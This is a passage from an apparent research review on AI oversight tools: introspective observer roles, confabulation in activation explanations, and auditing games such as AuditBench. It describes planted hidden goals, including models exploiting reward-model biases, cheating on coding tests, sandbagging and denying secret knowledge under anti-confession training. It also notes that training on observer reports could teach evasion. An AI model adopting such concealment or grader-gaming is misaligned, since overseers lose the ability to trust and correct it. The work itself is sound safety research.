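*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* makes the strongest recent case that sharing the target's weights helps. It adds an observer role to the conversation format of Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer can answer questions about the assistant at any point, and the assistant never sees the questions or the answers. Because both roles run on the same weights, the observer has access to the activations the model computes for the conversation, whereas an activation oracle usually receives only a selection of them.

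Giving the observer a separate role also lets the researchers train it for accuracy alone. The assistant's training rewards helpfulness and other qualities, and a model that has just made a false claim may repeat it to stay consistent. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked again, but the observer reported that it was false.

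The researchers trained the observer on two sets of nearly 25,000 examples each. In one set, it had to predict what the assistant would do with a prompt, and they obtained the answers by sampling five real responses. In the other, the assistant had followed an instruction the observer could not see, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to answer questions about the response. At the same time, another form of training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

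None of the final tests closely resembled this training. In one, Qwen estimated the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The transcript contained only that question and Qwen's estimate. The observer then had to say how Qwen's estimates would shift if the user had bet on the result, with any estimate above a threshold sending money to a bad cause. The correct answer was "downward", even though such a bet gives no information about the number of spots.

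The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907 over five groups of tests, higher than both the activation oracle and GLM-5.3, the more capable model that read only the transcript. To test whether the training data alone could explain the difference, the researchers trained two larger models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same examples about Qwen. Their means were 0.684 and 0.647 in the main text, but the best of the three Inkling-Small runs in the appendix reached only 0.663. The table uses the appendix's figures for the best run of each model.

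| Test | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a moral verdict to please the user | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Giving a false answer when the user states a harmful purpose | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| Claiming to be human or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Shifting estimates for irrelevant reasons | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
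| Mean | 0.907 | 0.663 | 0.647 |

At most part of the gap can be evidence of privileged access, though the paper regards it all as such. False claims to be human or to have run code are visible in the transcript, and GLM-5.3 detected them with an AUROC of 0.995 without any training on Qwen. Inkling-Small and Nemotron did only slightly better than chance, so they must have had a difficulty other than lack of privileged access, perhaps with the new role or the answer format. If Inkling-Small had matched GLM-5.3 on this test alone, its mean would have risen from 0.663 to about 0.74.

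Inkling-Small was also better than the observer at detecting false answers given under a harmful purpose, even though the target replied with only a single letter. Privileged access should have been especially useful here. The observer's clearest advantages over outside models were on flattery and shifted estimates, where the question is what Qwen would have said to a different prompt. As in the hint experiment, a model with Qwen's weights can answer this by drawing on its own tendencies.

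The observer may do better partly because it is more likely to report information Qwen already had. General training in honesty, with no examples about Qwen's own behaviour, raised the mean AUROC for direct questions to the assistant from 0.776 to 0.864, and an honesty prompt raised it to 0.884. Training the assistant on a version of the observer's data gave 0.877. The separate observer still scored highest, but honesty training alone gave about two-thirds as much improvement over the original 0.776.

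The observer's advantage disappeared when it reasoned before answering. It scored only 0.719 after its initial training, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.823, almost the same as the 0.822 of GLM-5.3, a much larger model. The researchers suspect that the answer format is the main cause. Without reasoning, they computed the score from the exact probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, whereas with reasoning the model had to state one rough percentage. Even so, a user who asks the observer to reason before giving a verdict should not expect the accuracy suggested by 0.907.

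In another test, each method was given only a user's prompt and had to predict features of a reply that Qwen had not yet written, such as its opening words. The activation oracle got 71% of its answers right, the observer 63%, GLM-5.3 48%, and an outside model trained on the observer's data 43%. A fifth of the oracle's training was spent predicting such replies, which probably helped. Still, the models with Qwen's weights or activations did better than those without when the answer wasn't already in the text.

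The researchers tested only one target model, and only on transcripts it had produced without written reasoning. They also warn that if training made the assistant deceptive, the deception might spread to the observer, because both roles use the same weights. This risk is smaller for outside monitors. They advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, since this could teach it to evade the observer.

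### Why the studies disagree

The choice of models can't fully explain the different results. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage with Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, while Li, Guo and colleagues found one with almost the same pair. But the tasks were very different. A model can easily work out how it would answer a multiple-choice question without a hint, but it is much harder to work out how often a certain mistake would appear in long replies to an edited prompt. The advantage was larger on the easier task, as we would expect if it comes from a model using its own likely answer.

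This doesn't explain every result, because Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a hint task with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile.

They also suggest that the amount of training data matters. On a varied task, both models first have to learn the target's general habits, and the target's special information might help only after that, so more data would reveal an advantage. The feature-labelling experiment showed the opposite pattern. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama had reached 71% of its final score for matching the correct labels, while Qwen had reached 35% of its own. The target's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as the other model caught up. Repeating the CHIVE comparison with several amounts of data would show which pattern holds for it.

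The comparison model can also make the target look better than it is. For a fair comparison, it must be able to read the transcript, use the answer format and, where the task involves activations, receive them through a good translation layer. Inkling-Small and Nemotron appear to have failed at either reading the transcript or using the answer format, and the 70B Llama with a random translation layer did not receive the activations properly. A comparison model that is very similar to the target can instead hide the target's advantage. If Li, Guo and colleagues had compared Llama-3.1-8B only with Llama-3-8B, they would have found no advantage on features.

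A stronger test would use many comparison models, from close relatives of the target to unrelated ones, and confirm that each can detect misbehaviour that is obvious from the text. Researchers could then plot each model's accuracy against its similarity to the target. If the target did no better than the trend predicts, its advantage would come from similarity, and evaluators who worry that a deceptive model might also deceive them about itself could use a close relative instead.

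## False statements in explanations

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text the target model was reading. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give this example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Text the target model read | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell" | A final clause that gives the man's "actual full name" as Kristopher Ellis, then his "real last name" as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell |

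The explanation has the right subject, a sentence that reveals somebody's real name. But all three names are invented, and they contradict one another. Two of them, "Gellell" and "Ellzell", resemble the true surname, "Grizzell".

### Checking an explanation claim by claim

To measure how often explanations contain false statements, researchers split them into single claims and have an LLM judge check each claim against the text. Lek and colleagues had their judge label a claim as supported if the text states or implies it, contradicted if the text conflicts with it, and unsupported if the text gives no basis for it. The judge must quote the text to label a claim supported or contradicted. The assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported. If an explanation correctly describes a text as a biography but names the wrong person and invents a birth year, its assertion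 risk is two-thirds.

The judge skips predictions about how the text will continue and claims about the model's hidden computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise checked only claims about the input. These confabulation rates therefore cover only false claims about text that an evaluator could read anyway, not false claims about what the target model represented or intended, which is what evaluators mostly want to know.

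Šekrst and Geld suggest using the measured rate as a lower bound when judging claims about the model's processing, because those are harder to verify. But being harder to verify doesn't necessarily make a claim more likely to be false. A verbaliser might describe a plan that dominates an activation more accurately than a name the target read 200 tokens earlier. The measured rate is a good reason to distrust unchecked claims, but an evaluator can't infer from it how many of them are wrong.

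### Reading for themes and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the errors of their Opus 4.6 NLA, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the NLA's claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the explanation cited a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

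The researchers also ran the NLA on the last 10 tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token appeared in explanations of the earlier ones. True claims were more likely to recur than false ones. They therefore advise evaluators to read NLA explanations for their themes and to give more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens. In the Jonn Hart example, a reader who followed this advice would accept that the text gives someone's real name and ignore the three candidates.

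These rules help with choosing what to investigate, but they don't make a claim reliable. About a third of the claims about themes were still wrong. Neighbouring activations also share much of their content, so a mistake that comes from that shared content can recur as easily as a true claim.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although one might expect training to replace false claims with true ones if true claims help reconstruction more.

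### Useful explanations full of false claims

Lek and colleagues tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. They checked the claims. They also gave a judge only the explanation and asked it to classify the original text in 12 ways, such as by topic, sentiment, tense or language.

| Target model | Correct classifications | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of the explanation those claims take up |
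|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can do well on classification and badly on the other measure because most of the classification questions are broad. The explanation with three wrong names, for example, still shows that the text is in English and about a person.

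A harder test used pairs of similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic and vocabulary but differ on who lent the book. Lek and colleagues ran this test on NLAs they had trained for three models. Assuming a judge without an explanation gives each answer a 50% chance, their scores imply that explanations from before reinforcement learning typically raised the right answer's chance to 60–67%. Explanations from later in training typically raised it to 68–82%. The explanations had become more informative about the particular text, even though more of their claims were false.

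### Does training increase confabulation?

The three NLAs, for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, followed Anthropic's training method. As FVE rose, so did an index of confabulation, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. The index is

$$I=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R}{R_0}+\frac{D}{D_0}\right)$$

where $R$ is the assertion risk, $D$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, such as unfinished or repetitive sentences, and $R_0$ and $D_0$ are their values before reinforcement learning.

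Writing defects can account for most of a rise in this index. Suppose assertion risk rises from 70% to 80% while defects double from 0.7 to 1.4 per explanation. The index rises from 1 to about 1.57, and seven-eighths of that increase comes from the defects. In the second half of training, assertion risk and the share of text taken up by false claims were at most 11 percentage points above their starting values, while defects were up by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation. FVE and the index also both rise during training, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Assertion risk did increase, however, which conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported.

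Zhang and Turner also found an increase. They trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims about 1,000 new texts. The share judged plausible, meaning that they fit the text, fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% afterwards.

Two groups using different judges therefore found the same direction of change on the same small model, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Anthropic. The difference in models may matter more, because the Claude models have much more capable verbalisers. The Opus 4.6 NLA also reached an FVE of only 0.61, compared with 0.70 for Zhang and Turner's and about 0.75 for Lek and colleagues', so its training may have stopped before an increase became visible. The starting summaries also differed, since Claude wrote Anthropic's and a Qwen model wrote Lek and colleagues'. Running one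 judge on all these NLAs at several stages of training would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement.

### How false claims survive training

A false claim can raise the verbaliser's reward if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation. Suppose the verbaliser can't recover "Di'Jonn Grizzell" from the activation. If it writes only "a person's real name", the reconstruction might be 40° away from the original, a squared error of $2(1-\cos 40^\circ)\approx 0.47$. If it adds "Scott Gellell", which resembles the real name, the angle might shrink to 30° and the error to about 0.27. Training would then favour the version with the false name. This would explain why deleting related false claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

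Training removes false statements that carry no information. Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, and reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 rounds. Explanations could have at most 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them. In another run, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the wording of its summaries. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations mentioned Carthage.

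False statements that vary with the text were much more persistent. The NLA that started from deliberately false summaries reached almost the usual FVE, but reinforcement learning raised its share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. The summaries weren't entirely false, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and these quotes may have provided most of the useful information. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner also suggest that the false statements may differ from text to text in a regular way, which the reconstructor could learn to use.

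Other false details may persist because they hardly affect the reconstruction reward, so training may do little to correct them. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original explanations reconstructed activations with a score of 0.84. Only 2.1% of the 1,517 changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, and 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02.

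The 2.1% is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control test, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the explanations' scores held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that reconstruction depends mainly on the general meaning. Linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered general meaning. Much of the detail may be missing from the activation, leaving the verbaliser to fill it in.

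Dingeto also found cases where the reconstruction depended on false wording. He trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, for which he knew every fact. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, in which a false word reliably carries information about the activation that the reconstructor uses. When he substituted a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, changing these false words had much less effect, while the effect of changing true words persisted. Ordinary NLA training can therefore produce such codes, but this doesn't show that the released NLAs contain them, and earlier tests on those NLAs found little sign of a code.

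His remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. During the target's training, small added predictors reward it for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In a model with 160 million weights, a new verbaliser's statements about the chosen words were right 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary target. A probe was more reliable than the verbaliser, ranking true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Evaluators can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further, and it covers only facts chosen in advance. A model could also store a fact in readable form without using it.

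### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task because the usual one sometimes gives no credit for true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors of length 1: right $(1,0)$, left $(-1,0)$, up $(0,1)$ or down $(0,-1)$. The reconstructor must return one vector $u$ of length 1. If it always returns "right", the squared distances to the four possibilities are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2.

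Now suppose the explanation correctly states that the vector is horizontal, which rules out "up" and "down". The reconstructor still can't choose between "right" and "left". If it returns "right", the squared distances are 0 and 4, and the average is again 2. No other choice does better, because the lowest possible average error is

$$\min_{\lVert u \rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-u \rVert^2 = 2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

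where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that remain possible. This average is zero both before and after the explanation, so the explanation earns nothing for ruling out half the possibilities.

Flow-NLA, their alternative, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the explanation. Suppose the true vector is "right" and the noisy copy is $(0.55, 0.5)$, with a noise level of 0.6 in each direction. Without the explanation, "right" has a probability of about 51% and "up" about 44%, so the best estimate lies between them, at $(0.48, 0.41)$, with a squared error of 0.44. If the explanation rules out "up" and "down", the best estimate becomes $(0.91, 0)$ and the error falls to 0.008, so the explanation now earns a reward.

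The reward combines errors across many noise levels, since an almost clean copy makes the explanation unnecessary and pure noise brings back the original problem. Lek and colleagues compared the result with the ordinary NLAs they had trained:

| Target model | Method | Correct classifications | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary NLA | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
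| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary NLA | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary NLA | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA reduced false claims on all three models with almost no change in classification accuracy, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. On pairs of similar texts, it did slightly worse than the ordinary NLA for Qwen and Gemma, so some of the improvement may come from vaguer explanations.

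The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. The four-directions example shows that ordinary training can ignore true information, but not that it encourages false claims. Flow-NLA still rewards anything that helps predict the activation, including a false name that resembles the right one. It also scores explanations with a running average of the reconstructor's recent versions, while the ordinary method uses only the current version, so the noise-removal task may not be the only cause of the improvement.

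### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even an NLA that never misreported its input could be wrong about the target model. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text correctly describes what the activation does. They imagine an explanation claiming that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. If someone then deleted the second claim, or replaced it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the edit changed the reconstruction.

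They therefore reject Anthropic's standard for a good explanation, which is accurate reconstruction. The experiment on deleting claims doesn't answer their objection, because all the deleted claims were about the input. They also argue that the experiment's results fit a measure of closeness better than a measure of truth, since related false claims helped more than unrelated ones.

The experiments with edited explanations are better evidence against Šekrst and Geld. In the rhyme experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation produced a vector that often changed Claude's rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that it came from changing Claude's activation and observing the output. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a word that led to the same vector but misdescribed the vector's role.

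The rhyme experiment supports the word "rabbit" in the explanation much more than the word "plan". If the explanation had said that Claude was remembering a rabbit from earlier in the text, instead of planning to end the next line with one, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" might have produced nearly the same vector and the same new rhyme. The evidence for a plan comes from the timing, since a change at the line break altered a word that Claude wrote at the end of the next line.

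The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" comes closer to testing a description, because the edit did not mention odd numbers, which Claude then chose more often. The edit also worked better than adding a random vector, so the shift toward odd numbers wasn't just the effect of disturbing the activation. But Claude's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

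Šekrst and Geld's argument against the reconstruction score succeeds, but NLAs can still be a useful source of hypotheses. They propose using the reconstructor to test descriptions more efficiently. An evaluator edits the part of an explanation that describes the activation's role and checks whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the evaluator marks that part as unverified. If it does, the evaluator adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts.

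This could help with hidden goals, where evaluators have no known answer to compare with. If an explanation includes the claim that a model is concealing a mistake from the user, for example, an evaluator could change "concealing" to "admitting" and see whether the model becomes more likely to mention the mistake. To rule out a general effect of the vector, the evaluator would also need to add it in conversations where there was nothing to admit. But in Dingeto's test, changing a specific claim about the input rarely moved the reconstruction. If the same is true of claims about a model's goals, most of them will remain unverified.

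## Tests on models with planted flaws

Evaluators can't check a claim about a model's hidden goal unless someone knows what the goal is, so researchers use auditing games. One team trains a hidden behaviour or goal into a model, and another team, or an AI agent, tries to find it with a given set of tools. Researchers measure how much a tool helps by running the same investigation with and without it.

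People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and few are qualified to play. AI agents can start fresh as often as researchers like, so most recent games use them.

### A model that exploited its graders

Marks and colleagues (2025) ran the first full game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their planted goal involved reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training so that high-scoring responses become more likely. If a reward model has a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same target model, describe two stages of training:

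1. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 read documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, mixed in with its ordinary training text. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

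The chocolate was only a symptom. To win, an investigator had to discover that the model was exploiting what it took to be known errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in the earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the documents about the fictional study. The result is hard to apply elsewhere because outside evaluators rarely have a model's training data, and a flaw that arises by accident may have no document that describes it.

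Teams without access to a model's internals did worse in another game, in which the targets deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that such access was not enough to identify those models.

### Agents as investigators

Anthropic then gave the Marks game to an AI agent, which could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent guessed from the target's internals that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it.

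A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. The researchers therefore ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

Repetition alone could produce a gain of this size. If each agent succeeds independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

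$$1-0.87^4 \approx 0.43$$

With more than four agents, a 42% success rate would mean that the agents tended to fail together or that the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a target model to look for worrying behaviour. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many transcripts that a person had to review.

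The 13% and 42% figures may be too optimistic, because the researchers used the Marks game both to develop and to test the investigating agent. They also warn that the agent has difficulties a person wouldn't, such as keeping track of a long investigation. A tool that helps the agent might therefore not help a human auditor.

Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. But SAEs helped only when their own training data included the documents about the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAEs were working as a complicated search engine for those documents.

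### The same game with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training an NLA and an SAE on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no knowledge of the published game. With no access to the target's training data, it won more than four times as often with the NLA as without it. Its success rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13% because the investigator and its software were different.

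In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the NLA's explanations of the response. Some described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the target had written anything.

SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to the hidden goal, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

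The agent's success also depended on what else it could search:

| Training data available to the agent | Effect of adding the NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success rose from under 3% to 12–15% |
| Only the first stage, which included the fictional study | No benefit, because searching already worked well |
| All stages | Success rose |

Agents with only the first stage's data did better than agents with data from every stage. Agents with all the data assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Those with only the first stage's data often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately.

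The NLA developers made success easier in this test by training the NLA at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about individual biases but not reward models. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and might have to train NLAs at several.

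The researchers also changed the grading rules because they thought the old ones gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals. They added a clause to credit such evidence, adjusted the rules until the LLM judge's grades agreed with those of two authors on 22 reports, and then kept the rules fixed for all the runs. The change is reasonable, because a report can identify the goal from the activations. But it favours the kind of evidence that NLAs produce, and the researchers who made the change had also developed the tool.

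The NLA had another advantage that evaluators could reproduce. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. The verbaliser might have detected a chocolate recipe in the activation and added the idea of reward-model bias from its own weights. This makes no difference for finding the flaw, because the knowledge came from the target either way, but it does matter for a claim that the target was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe. Researchers could test this by running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 that had not been trained on the study. If the explanations still mentioned reward models, the verbaliser would be supplying the idea.

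Anthropic calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and interprets the results cautiously. It has released an NLA for Llama-3.3-70B, the model used to build the main set of targets in AuditBench, so an independent group could now test NLAs on a wider range of flaws.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

Testing a tool on one model can't establish whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or reserving praise for Anthropic's researchers, appear only in particular settings.

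The researchers trained each behaviour into four models, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. They planted it with either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then collected prompts that made a model confess and wrote replies that did not reveal the behaviour. One method of training against confession used only these replies as good examples. The other, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as bad examples and made the models more secretive.

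Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the target and write the target's system prompt. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. This standard is lenient, because an evaluator in a real audit would have to work out which of the ten was right.

The best tools didn't read activations. They exploited the ways in which software can make a language model produce text:

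- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling writes the first words of the target's reply, so that the target has to continue from them.

For each of these, the researchers also built a version in which a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

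| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| None | 35.5% | 0 |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Stored Petri transcripts and their summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 |
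| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. On these targets, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. Activation oracles and one kind of steering helped most, while SAEs added little on any type of target. On models with KTO training, the five tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

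Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest targets. These models had learned from documents, and continuing a document resembles that training, so the tool may have worked partly by getting the models to reproduce the content of those documents. On the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and KTO training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 made the agent worse.

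An agent can also fail because the target rarely shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against an ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and, with confidence, exceed the ordinary model's rate by at least 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. Sheshadri and colleagues' main results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. A model could meet that weaker requirement while still behaving normally most of the time.

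### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Tools in AuditBench often produced relevant evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could use prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. The helper model solved this problem by writing varied prompts itself, so the agent didn't have to come up with them.

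A tool can also distract an agent from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and about half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri helped with behaviour that develops over several messages, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 for a model that defers to users even when they are wrong. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. The Petri runs used its standard scenarios, many of which concern sabotage, so scenarios written for more ordinary faults might have worked better.

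Honesty steering distracted the agent in a different way. Steered models often falsely reported misbehaviour, and the agent spent its time investigating these reports.

The agent also sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more cheerful during a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

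When an agent does follow up the evidence, a tool can make a large difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAEs, which showed features related to regulation, and 14 with activation oracles. The researchers had used this model as one of 12 targets to refine their tools, so the gains might be smaller on a new model. Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 runs without access to the model's internals.

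Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. A low score in AuditBench could therefore mean that the tool provides poor evidence or that this agent used it badly. Giving the tool's output to a stronger agent, or to a person, would help show which.

### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested the tools on a narrower task in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family denied knowing the user's gender, as did some of the models used to test activation oracles. An LLM auditor then had to guess the secret from each technique's output.

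Prefilling techniques did best in all three settings, ahead of those that used the model's internals. If a reply has to begin with words that presuppose the secret, the model may complete the sentence before producing a denial.

In AuditBench, by contrast, prefilling without a helper gave no improvement. This may be because the AuditBench agent had to decide what to write, whereas Cywiński and colleagues applied their techniques themselves and gave the auditor the results. The secrets in their tests were also narrower than AuditBench's behaviours. Someone who suspects that a model knows the user's gender can write a suitable opening, but an agent looking for any of many possible flaws has much less information to guide its choice of words.

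### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The main objection to all these games is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on thousands of examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this changes the model's activations even on unrelated text.

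They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, and $h_{i,j}$ is either model's activation at token $j$ of text $i$. Averaging largely cancels differences that depend on a particular text, leaving mostly what fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text.

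The researchers then turned this average into likely words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model generated text. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the average made it write about baking instead.

They tested this on 33 models, most of which had been trained on false facts. Others had been trained to give harmful advice, express a love of cats or play Taboo, the secret-word game also used to test activation oracles. An agent built on GPT-5 received the results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

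The agent with the traces was much less successful at finding details, scoring 4 or more out of 5 on only 30% of the models. The agent without them did so on 1%. For false facts, identifying the topic, such as cake baking, was enough to score 2. An auditing tool could therefore do well in a similar test by detecting the topic of the fine-tuning data, without revealing what the model had learned to do.

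Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model does better in training if it always represents that subject. When they removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace, so a flaw that arose during such training would probably be harder to find this way.

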